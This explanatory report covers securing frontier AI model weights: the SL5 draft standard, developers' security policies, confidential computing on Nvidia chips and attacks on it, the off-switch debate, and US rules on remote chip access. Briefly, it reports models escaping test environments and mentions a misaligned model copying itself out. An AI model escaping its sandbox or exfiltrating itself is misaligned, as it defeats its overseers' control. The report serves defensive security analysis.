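In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It includes security staff from AI developers, data-centre companies, chip suppliers and government. Its *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that the best current practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, and that on the present course AI research will probably be automated before they reach it. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that market forces alone will not solve the problem, even though AI companies have strong reasons to protect their property.

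Thiergart and colleagues published the Task Force's first draft standard in March 2026. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft builds on the US government's general catalogue of security controls and adds controls specific to AI. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so that a developer could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

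Under the draft, a developer would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. It would store the weights in even more isolated enclaves within that network, each in a single building. Only tested and signed code could run in the enclaves, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would still hold if every other defence failed. Larger transfers between enclaves would require encrypted storage devices. Traffic between buildings would pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the data.

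This would add equipment costs, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the bandwidth limit may also make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which requires exchanging large amounts of data between them. They speculate that sites could exchange their updates once a day by physical delivery. They have not settled whether long-distance links could ever be secure enough to make physical delivery unnecessary.

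Under the draft, developers would also specify security features in their chip purchase contracts. They would have to ask for these features while the chip maker is still designing the chip, because nobody can add them to a finished chip. Before accepting a delivery, the developer would test a sample, for example by checking that the chips reject unsigned firmware. It would use several suppliers for critical components where possible, and add other protections where the market does not allow that.

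Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They recognise that a misaligned model might try to copy itself out, but the first draft has no measures specific to that threat. They expect many of the defences against states to work against such a model too. The lack of specific measures matters more since the summer of 2026, when models from several developers got out of test environments.

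The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy security chief and the technology chief of Irregular, the company behind the misconfigured tests. The draft says that being thanked does not mean endorsing it, and these people's contributions do not commit their companies to adopting it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI commit to

The two companies' current policies differ in how they separate promises from aspirations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. The policy mentions that these include "a number of noteworthy security controls"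 but does not list the controls there.

Anthropic addresses suppliers in its recommendations for the industry, which call for precautions against theft such as "centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates". It expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. For its own models with that capability, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. Anthropic says of the recommendations as a whole that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

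Anthropic justifies this split by arguing that if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument applies more strongly to pausing development than to securing packages or vetting vendors, which take money and time but do not require a developer to stop competing.

In May 2025, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Until then it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's influence. RAND's SL3, by contrast, covers insider threats. The exclusion is relevant to suppliers because malware that runs with an employee's permissions looks much like a malicious employee. RAND likewise says that defences against insiders also work against outsiders who pose as them.

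OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets new legal requirements and describes its security. OpenAI says it encrypts the weights of unreleased models, monitors them continuously and uses access controls such as "multi-party approval". It screens and trains employees and contractors. It also says it runs models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from other systems, with "restricted egress by default", meaning that outgoing connections are limited unless someone allows them.

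These are mostly statements about what OpenAI already does, so readers can check them against events. Its agents were getting onto the internet around the time the framework came out, weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI may well have restricted connections by default and still left a way around the restriction. But outsiders could learn little from the phrase about how weak the barrier was.

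Neither policy covers hardware suppliers in much detail. OpenAI mentions access controls and inspections at the sites that host its systems. Anthropic's 2024 plan covers buying employees' computers from vetted manufacturers, but not AI chips. OpenAI's list of security measures also has no entry for software suppliers. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, and its reports on the Axios and TanStack attacks show that it has package controls, so a control may exist without being listed. But the framework contains no commitment on software suppliers that outsiders could hold OpenAI to.

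OpenAI's main safety policy remains its *Preparedness Framework*. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI promises to confirm internally that its safeguards are sufficient and to "show externally" that they are. By August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version and tightening its sandboxes, network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

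### How much outsiders can check

OpenAI supports its claims with outside audits and certificates, including SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. The Frontier Model Forum recommends independent audits even where no rule requires them. In a SOC 2 Type II audit, an independent auditor tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of time. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company manages information security systematically. Neither gives a company a RAND level or shows whether a state-backed group could steal the weights.

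Anthropic promises that a third party will review, about once a year, whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. Under the policy, the review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so Anthropic could pass it by publishing its reports on time, even if its defences were poor. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports, in which it describes its security measures and has to disclose noteworthy changes. These reports make its claims easier to follow over time but don't independently verify them.

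Some outside assessments rely on public documents alone. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the April 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but objected that the framework generally does not state how much assurance its safeguards should provide and so "isn't much of a commitment". It added that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to capabilities at the highest, "Critical" level. This soon became a practical problem, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity.

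A reviewer who reads only a developer's policies can spot vague commitments but can't tell whether model weights are stored in the wrong place. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops. That would fall short even of SL2, which requires developers to keep weights only on servers. The speaker named no company, and the practice may have ended since, but only someone with inside access could confirm that.

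Developers reply that publishing security details would help attackers. Anthropic reserves the right to remove information from its Risk Reports if someone could use it to cause harm. RAND accepts that security teams hold information they cannot responsibly share. But it warns that when a breach could harm the public, one team's peculiar view of security can affect people far outside the company. Outsiders therefore need at least to understand how a company's measures protect against attacks.

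Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, such as which security products they use and which flaws they haven't fixed, because these would help an attacker. The RAND security level that an independent team assigned after trying to break in would help much less, although a low level might attract attention before the developer could fix the problem. A developer could publish the level after a delay and give the details only to the reviewers.

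Anthropic's policy already contains part of this arrangement. Outside reviewers would see nearly unredacted Risk Reports and say publicly whether the redactions were justified. Anthropic must arrange a review only when a report both covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and omits information that matters for judging the risk. The trust that oversees the company can also request one. Anthropic would choose reviewers for their experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from testing whether someone can steal the weights. It may divide a report among several experts, so it could include a security specialist, but the policy does not require one.

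## Who secures the hardware: chip maker, cloud operator or developer?

A developer can check its software packages and restrict staff access but still lose its model weights if someone else can read the memory of the machines it rents. That could be the cloud operator, one of the operator's employees, or a hacker who has taken over the operator's systems. Chip makers offer confidential computing, in which the hardware hides data from the operator while a program is using it, but this works only if several companies each do their part.

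### From the factory key to the decryption key

Suppose a developer wants to run a new model on Nvidia H100 chips in a rented data centre. It encrypts the weights and copies them to the operator's storage. To run the model, the developer has to send the decryption key to a machine it has never seen, so it needs evidence that the key will stay secret there.

Each Nvidia chip gets a unique secret key at the factory, stored in tiny fuses that nobody can reset. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together Nvidia's design from patents, open-source code and experiments on H100s. They report that only one small security processor inside the chip can read this key. Nvidia issues a certificate for each chip, which lets a customer tell a real Nvidia chip from an imitation. Nvidia depends on its manufacturers to build the design unaltered and, if they handle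 the keys, to keep no copies.

When the server starts, the chip checks its firmware before running it, a process called secure boot. Code that nobody can change checks the signature on the first part of the firmware, and each part then helps to check the next. Some servers have a separate security chip that also checks the first part. Secure boot stops an operator from loading altered firmware, but it doesn't stop a thief who has Nvidia's signing key.

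The AI chip cannot protect the weights by itself, because they pass through the server's ordinary processor on their way to the chip. That processor, usually from Intel or AMD, has to run the developer's program in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory it encrypts and hides from the operator's software. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) adds that the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers, must also support this. The server builder therefore has to install a processor that supports confidential virtual machines, and the operator has to enable them.

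The next step is attestation. The AI chip combines its factory secret with hashes of the firmware it has loaded, derives a new key from the result and signs a report with that key. The report can hold 64 measurements of the chip's firmware and settings. A program in the confidential virtual machine compares these measurements with a list of correct values from Nvidia, and checks with another Nvidia service whether the chip's certificates are still valid. The processor produces its own signed report on the virtual machine.

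The last step is to release the key that decrypts the model weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the developer Anthropic, explains how this can work. The program in the virtual machine generates a new key pair and includes the public key in the attestation report it sends to a key server. The server checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. Only the program that generated the pair can decrypt the reply, so a cloud operator that copies it can't read it. The program then decrypts the weights and encrypts them again before sending them to the AI chip.

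These checks establish which program is running, but they cannot show that it is safe, because a program with a bug that leaks weights could still pass them all. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the developer and the operator to be able to read the program's source code. They also want a build process that gives everyone the same result, so each party can confirm that the finished program matches the code. They advise using as little third-party code as possible, because a tampered package in this program would have direct access to the decrypted weights.

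The developer also has to decide where to keep the key server. The operator's own key service is the most convenient choice, but the operator, or anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account there, could change the rules and release the key to themselves. Running a key server on the developer's own machines avoids this risk, but the developer then has to build and protect the server itself. For RAND's SL4 and SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the key server has to run inside the protected memory, so that the key never leaves it. This is hard with some current products, which give the protected program no permanent place to store a key.

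| Step | Who has to do what | What the developer still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Factory key | The chip maker designs the key storage and issues certificates; the foundry builds the design unaltered | Nobody copied the key or changed the design |
| Firmware and start-up | The chip maker signs firmware and guards its signing key; the operator keeps firmware up to date | The signed firmware has no serious flaws |
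| Protected memory | The server builder fits a suitable processor; the operator turns the protection on | The processor maker's isolation works |
| Attestation | The chip maker publishes correct values and withdraws bad certificates; the developer rejects machines that fail | The chip maker's list is right |
| Key release | The developer runs the key server and limits who can change its rules | The operator, if the key server is in its cloud |
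| Use of the weights | The developer supplies a program that leaks nothing; the operator guards the building | Nobody tampers with the machine by hand |

A failed attestation check does not always mean an attack. NVIDIA warns that chips of the H100's generation that have undergone a memory repair can fail attestation with certain older drivers, and it recommends a newer driver. An operator that gets used to dismissing such failures might also dismiss one caused by an attack.

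### What confidential computing promises

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) says confidential computing on these chips is supposed to protect weights, prompts and answers in the processor, on the link to the AI chip, in the AI chip's memory and on the connections between AI chips. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100.

The H100 offers less protection. It blocks the operator's software from reading its memory but does not encrypt that memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025). It also leaves the fast connections between H100s unprotected, so a confidential program has to send data between the chips through the server's processor instead. This matters most for the largest models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would need at least 25 just to hold the weights.

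Even without flaws, confidential computing leaves several risks. An operator can still switch the machine off or refuse to run it. The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers a model only while it answers users, and an insecure backup elsewhere would defeat it. If the developer trains the model outside protected memory, a readable copy of the weights exists before confidential computing protects them. A thief can also copy the encrypted weights and wait for someone to steal the key or break the encryption.

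Gu and colleagues tested what an operator can still see. They found that on the H100, Nvidia encrypts the content of commands between the processor and the AI chip but leaves most of the accompanying information readable. An attacker could follow the chip's activity and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop commands. The time some transfers take could also reveal their size, but these leaks fall far short of letting an attacker read the weights.

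They also complain more generally that much of Nvidia's design is secret. After they turned on confidential mode, 1,042 of the chip's control fields, only 0.02% of those they scanned, still returned values to the operator's side. No public document explains all of these fields. A developer that uses confidential mode needs to trust the operator less but the chip maker more, and it can inspect only part of the chip maker's work.

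### Attacks outside the chip makers' promises

In 2025 researchers published two practical attacks on confidential computing, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both require an attacker to place a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the processor encrypting the same data at the same memory address identically each time, which lets an attacker learn from patterns without breaking the encryption. Chip makers can fix this only by changing the hardware.

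TEE.fail works against recent server processors from Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers who discovered the attack say it also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips, because Nvidia's system relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine. In the example above, an attacker with access to the server might fake a passing report and obtain the developer's decryption key.

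Both processor makers replied that they had never promised their products would stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice to customers, confirms that these physical attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. After the Battering RAM attack, Intel urged customers to protect their machines physically, according to SecurityWeek.

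Nvidia sets a different limit on the attacks its products are supposed to withstand. Its threat model, as Gu and colleagues describe it, includes tapping the link between the processor and the AI chip but excludes opening the chip package to probe the memory inside. But an attacker who can get the secrets from the processor doesn't need to open the Nvidia chip, so in practice the weaker of the two chips' security guarantees applies to the whole server.

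The developer chose confidential computing so that it would not have to trust the operator, but it still has to trust the operator's guards and technicians. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist physical attacks better. That is true of attacks by outsiders, but it is much less reassuring if the attacker has bribed a technician or a government can give the operator orders. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list protection against physical attacks among RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5, and with these processors that protection has to come mainly from the building's physical security.

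The developer therefore carries most of the risk unless its contract with the operator says otherwise. AMD's notice disclaims liability for the use of the hardware it describes and refers buyers to their signed agreements. A developer that rents its servers usually has no such agreement with AMD, so it would have to get any compensation from the operator.

A chip maker may still release a fix for an attack that its own rules treat as out of scope, if firmware can solve the problem. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another flaw that requires physical access, and AMD released firmware updates for it in December 2025.

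Other attacks need no physical access, and it is harder for a chip maker to exclude these from its security promises. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes one in which a malicious operator could use altered start-up firmware to read a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD treats that firmware as untrusted because operators control it, so its security promises cover this kind of attack.

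*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation keys of an older generation of AMD server processors. A later firmware update may not help once an attacker has that secret, because they could sign a report that falsely shows the update is installed. The safest response for a developer would be to stop accepting reports from that generation.

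Attackers and chip makers are in a similar race over memory faults. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring cells flip. *GPUHammer* (2025), the University of Toronto experiment that wrecked a model's accuracy, demonstrated the first such attack on Nvidia chips. Nvidia advised owners to turn on error correction, which is automatic on Hopper and Blackwell chips that have it built in, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. On older cards, error correction reduces performance by roughly 10%, Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*.

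In August 2026 four Toronto researchers published GPUThor, an attack that defeats that error correction. On four workstation cards, it lets an ordinary program take full control of the host computer, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August, and the researchers scheduled the release of their attack code for 15 November, giving operators about twelve weeks to react. The results show that a chip maker's standard advice can go out of date within about a year, but they do not show that frontier developers' clusters are vulnerable, because those developers train on data-centre chips with a different kind of memory.

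### What the cloud operator has to do

The cloud operator controls the building, the staff and the software that keeps customers apart. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) lists conventional measures the company expects from operators, including fortified sites, constant monitoring, two-person rules, the destruction of old data, and a ban on carrying storage devices in or out. OpenAI also wants operators to ensure that an attacker who controls one customer's machines cannot reach model weights on another's.

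Guarding against the operator's own staff is harder. OpenAI wrote that unauthorised cloud engineers and technicians must not be able to reach the weights, nor must anyone who steals their passwords or bribes them. Amazon designed its Nitro system to give its staff no access to what customers run, and promises this in its service terms. Customers can hardly test that promise from outside, so Amazon had a security firm, NCC Group, examine it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite that review as an example of how an operator can support its claims.

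Cloud contracts usually make the operator responsible for protecting the buildings and machines, and the customer responsible for protecting whatever it puts on them. This leaves some gaps for model weights. For example, an operator's staff may be unable to log into a rented machine but still able to copy it, shut it down or change its security settings through the administration system. A promise about who can look inside the machine does not cover these actions, so a developer has to ask separately who can change the settings and whether one person can do it alone.

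Responsibility for patching is also split between the cloud operator and the developer. AMD or Intel writes updates for the processor's firmware, and only the operator can install them. But part of the AI chip's firmware comes with Nvidia's driver, which in a confidential setup runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so a developer that rents such machines may have to update that part itself. If each side assumes the other is handling the updates, an old version could stay in use for months.

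Attestation can help because the developer can set its key server to refuse machines with outdated firmware. AMD's December advisory lists a status bit alongside each update, which presumably lets a remote customer check that the update is installed. But if the operator is slow to update, the developer would have fewer machines to use. A contract could set deadlines for urgent updates and say who pays for the idle chips.

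The operator also has to learn about problems that have no patch. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a warning from a research computing network to its member sites, says that GPUThor had no CVE, the standard reference number for a security flaw. A tool that searches only for known numbers would miss it. Sims reports that operators can reduce the danger from related attacks by changing a setting to restrict the AI chip's access to the computer's main memory.

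Retired software is easier to overlook. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in the program that loads its weights and replaces the program. If the key server still accepts the old version, an attacker can run that version on a machine they control, pass attestation without forging anything, and exploit the flaw to steal the weights. Only the developer can prevent this, however careful the operator is.

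The cloud operator's and the developer's logs each show only part of an attack. The operator can see who entered the building, opened a server or changed a setting, while the developer's key server records which machines asked for the decryption key. A technician's visit and an extra request for the key may both look normal until the two sides compare logs. Confidential computing makes this cooperation more important because it disables many of the tools an operator could use to watch a program run, so it could hide a thief's program as well as a developer's weights.

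### What developers have asked for

OpenAI published its six proposed security measures in May 2024, when confidential computing for AI chips was just reaching the market. The measure aimed most directly at chip makers called for AI chips that can prove their identity. Model weights would stay encrypted until they reached such a chip, and only chips belonging to authorised parties could decrypt them. OpenAI warned that the success of confidential computing was "far from given". The other five measures covered data centres, customer separation, audits designed for AI, the use of AI in cyber defence, and more research into layered security.

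Chip makers have since delivered some of this. Blackwell encrypts memory and connections, which fills the H100's most obvious gaps. But adoption has lagged. In September 2025, *Confidential LLM Inference* reported that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered H100s in confidential mode for regular use, and that no cloud offered Blackwell's B100 that way.

OpenAI has also begun to design its own hardware. It says that Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom for running models, will be installed in the first data centres by the end of 2026. Designing chips gives OpenAI more influence over security features, but also some of the chip maker's duties, such as deciding how to protect the factory key and fixing design flaws. It will still depend on a foundry, and on an operator wherever it rents space. For partner sites abroad, OpenAI requires its direct approval for access and says that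 some advanced models may be too risky for some locations.

Anthropic's work is more detailed about what each party must guarantee. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic announced that it was researching ways to give users a cryptographic guarantee of privacy. Under the reference design in the accompanying paper with Pattern Labs, operators should isolate programs in hardware, keep the root of trust's private key from leaking, and limit what their staff can reach. The design does not show that Anthropic's own weights have this protection.

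*OpenPcc* (2026) proposes an open system in response to Anthropic's design. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a product in which Cohere, a smaller developer, already runs models in confidential virtual machines. Cohere says that an independent service checks the attestation reports. That service, Intel Trust Authority, is independent of the cloud operator but not of Intel, whose processors are among those Cohere lists.

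*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027. It argues that stealing the weights would then require breaking the same protections that guard users' messages. That would give developers a commercial reason to pay for protecting both.

### The dispute over off-switches

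Developers want hardware that keeps intruders out, and some US policymakers also want a way to shut it down remotely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator met with Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market under US export rules, and demanded documentation. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips, according to *Nvidia warns of disaster*, a press report from that August.

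Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, denied this the following week in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The denial is hard for outsiders to check because so much of the design is secret. The undocumented fields that Gu and colleagues found are not evidence of a backdoor, but they show why a suspicious customer might want evidence beyond Nvidia's blog post.

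Reber mainly argues that any built-in off-switch is itself a weakness, because anyone who steals the means to operate it, or finds a flaw in it, could disable other people's machines. Nvidia's chips also run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar, so a switch in every chip would threaten those systems as well as AI companies. Reber cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US introduced in 1993. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government access made people distrust the system. He accepts optional software that the user controls, such as a feature that wipes a lost phone, but objects to a function that the owner cannot remove.

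Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose a remote switch, since it would make its chips harder to sell abroad, but its security argument still holds. A switch that works on every chip would attract the most capable attackers, and its owner could never be sure that no one else had learned to use it.

However, the argument is weaker against other kinds of off-switch. In 2024, OpenAI proposed research into remote "kill switches" that isolate a data centre or wipe its data after a suspected break-in. Its hardware chief has since called for real-time kill switches in AI clusters and monitoring for abnormal behaviour, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*. A switch that the data centre's owner controls and understands is closer to the phone feature that Reber accepts. An attacker who takes it over could shut down a site or destroy its data, but could not disable every Nvidia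 chip in the world.

Supporters of off-switches could also reply that chips already depend on single points of failure. All of Nvidia's firmware checks rely on its signing keys. If Nvidia withdrew a chip's certificate, any key server that checked with Nvidia would refuse to send that chip a decryption key. For a developer that relies on attestation, this would have much the same effect as a remote off-switch, although the chip could still do other work. Nvidia evidently accepts these risks in exchange for better security. But adding another single point of failure would not necessarily be harmless, especially if the owner could not avoid it by turning a feature off.

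The risk of a switch therefore depends on who can use it, how many machines it affects, whether the owner has agreed to it, and whether outsiders can inspect it. A switch that needed approval from several parties and covered only one site would be much safer than a secret one in every chip. Better engineering would help a customer in China less, because that customer's main worry is that the US government could order Nvidia to use the switch.

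## What must chip makers and data centres know about their customers?

The US government, which Chinese buyers fear could switch off their chips, is itself concerned about who is using them. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since October 2022. Until November 2026, however, Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could often rent them abroad. *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, mentions data centres in South-East Asia as one source of rented chips.

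A new US rule also restricts large chip rentals. It makes suppliers and data centres responsible for finding out who uses the chips, and sometimes who their customers' customers are. These checks are meant to protect other people from what a customer might do with AI, and do little to protect AI systems from theft.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and companies already have to comply, though BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise it. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*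 (2026) takes this as a sign that the government was split over the rule.

### When a supplier needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, a restricted company access to a large amount of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

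The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and a customer reaches the threshold with about 760 H100s. It takes fewer chips if they are newer and faster.

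A customer's access at several sites is added together if the sites are linked. Suppose a Chinese company rents 400 H100s at each of two data centres. Each site gives it about 6.3 million TPP, well below the threshold, but together they give it about 12.6 million. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres are linked if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. If the two sites are not linked, the company seems to stay under the threshold at both. A company could therefore rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators without any of them needing a licence, unless BIS finds that they are linked in some other way.

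The law firms also differ on how to count computing power. Katten advises operators to track it for each group of related customers, while WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that all companies covered by the rule receive at a site. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 chips in the same building, they are under the threshold by Katten's method but could be over it by WilmerHale's. Until BIS clarifies this, it is safer for an operator to add the two companies' chips together.

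The threshold is low compared with what frontier developers use for training. But 760 H100s could run about 30 copies of the two-terabyte model from the earlier example, which needs at least 25 chips just to hold its weights. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, so a low threshold fits its purpose. It also means checking a larger number of ordinary commercial customers.

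### What counts as knowing

A supplier can't avoid the rule by asking no questions, because "knowledge" under US export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out. BIS also expects suppliers to collect and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, according to The National Law Review (2026). These records should show whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control those customers, directly or indirectly.

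If the data centre will not or cannot provide this information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Otherwise, BIS presumes the supplier knew about a prohibited use. For example, a distributor might receive an order for 1,000 chips from a data centre in Spain whose largest tenant resells computing power and won't name its clients. The distributor could persuade the reseller to name them, apply for a licence or turn down the order. It could not safely ship the chips on the grounds that the data centre itself is Spanish.

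According to Katten, the rule also applies when a customer elsewhere that is not itself restricted trains models for a restricted company, takes part in their training or provides models to it. For example, a Singaporean start-up might rent 1,000 H100s to train a model for a Chinese retailer. Checking the start-up's ownership would not reveal the retailer's involvement, so the operator has to ask what the start-up is building and for whom. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to that information.

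It can be hard to tell whether a customer's ownership triggers the licence requirement. Most of the law firms say the requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Jones Day describes it more broadly, as covering companies owned or controlled by people or entities in restricted countries. A company with its head office in Singapore and mostly Chinese shareholders could be covered under Jones Day's description but not under the other, so a supplier would be wise to ask BIS before shipping to a data centre that serves it.

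A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on customer checks, and that a later change to a prohibited use would require BIS's permission. The rule continues to apply after the sale. If a data centre begins to serve a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, and whoever makes that change needs a licence. WilmerHale notes that this includes an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that there is no exemption for foreign data centres run by US companies.

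Katten suggests contract terms that would help operators comply, such as a ban on resale to restricted companies and rights to audit customers and suspend or terminate their service. But these terms do not let an operator see what is running on its machines. If a customer uses confidential computing, the operator cannot see the customer's program and has to rely mainly on ownership records, payments and the customer's promises. A shell company with convincing documents could pass such a check.

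The rule also requires foundries and packaging firms to check chip designers. They must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres. For designers with links to certain countries, the rule removes two ways of overcoming that presumption. The National Law Review advises foundries and packaging firms to screen each designer's location and its ultimate parent separately. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the rule and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

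| Party | What it has to find out | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker, server builder or distributor that exports chips | Who uses the data centre and who owns those users | Keep records, resolve warning signs, notify the recipient and get a licence where necessary |
| Operator of a data centre abroad | Who its customers are, who owns them and for whom they train or supply models | Answer suppliers' questions and get a licence before exceeding the threshold |
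| Foundry or packaging firm | Where the chip's designer and its ultimate parent are | Treat certain advanced chips as data-centre chips unless the designer qualifies for an exception |

### Existing customers, five more countries and the exceptions

A data centre that was already giving restricted companies this much computing power before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. An operator in Malaysia that misses the deadline might therefore lose access to new chips, but it is less clear that keeping an existing customer would break the law.

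Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable and can add other countries to the list. Holland & Knight reports a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies. BIS has warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

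Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent do not need a licence for the five countries, as long as the exporter reports each transaction to BIS the following month. The report must list the parties, their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the total TPP. An American cloud company can keep supplying its site in Malaysia without a licence, but it still needs one if it rents too much of that site's computing power to a restricted company.

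The remote-access control has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for users. It lets a Chinese online shop, for example, rent chips abroad to choose which products each visitor sees. The chips must do nothing else, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify. Katten found an inconsistency, because BIS also says in its introduction to the rule that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

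Malaysia plans its own checks on data centres, which will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, its trade minister said in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use could be a useful cross-check because a data centre would draw less electricity if thousands of its chips were removed, but it would not show who is renting the chips that remain.

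### Whether BIS has the authority

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to hold, with limited exceptions, that providing computing power "would not be subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes May 2025 guidance on cloud providers that train models for Chinese companies. The guidance treated supplying chips to such a provider as a warning sign of possible use for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rental of computing power remained largely outside the rules.

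In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) began considering sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where it had previously presumed it would refuse. The buyer has to check its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. In May, BIS confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need a licence to receive advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). This made it harder for a Chinese company to obtain chips through an office abroad, but it could still rent access to chips that someone else owned.

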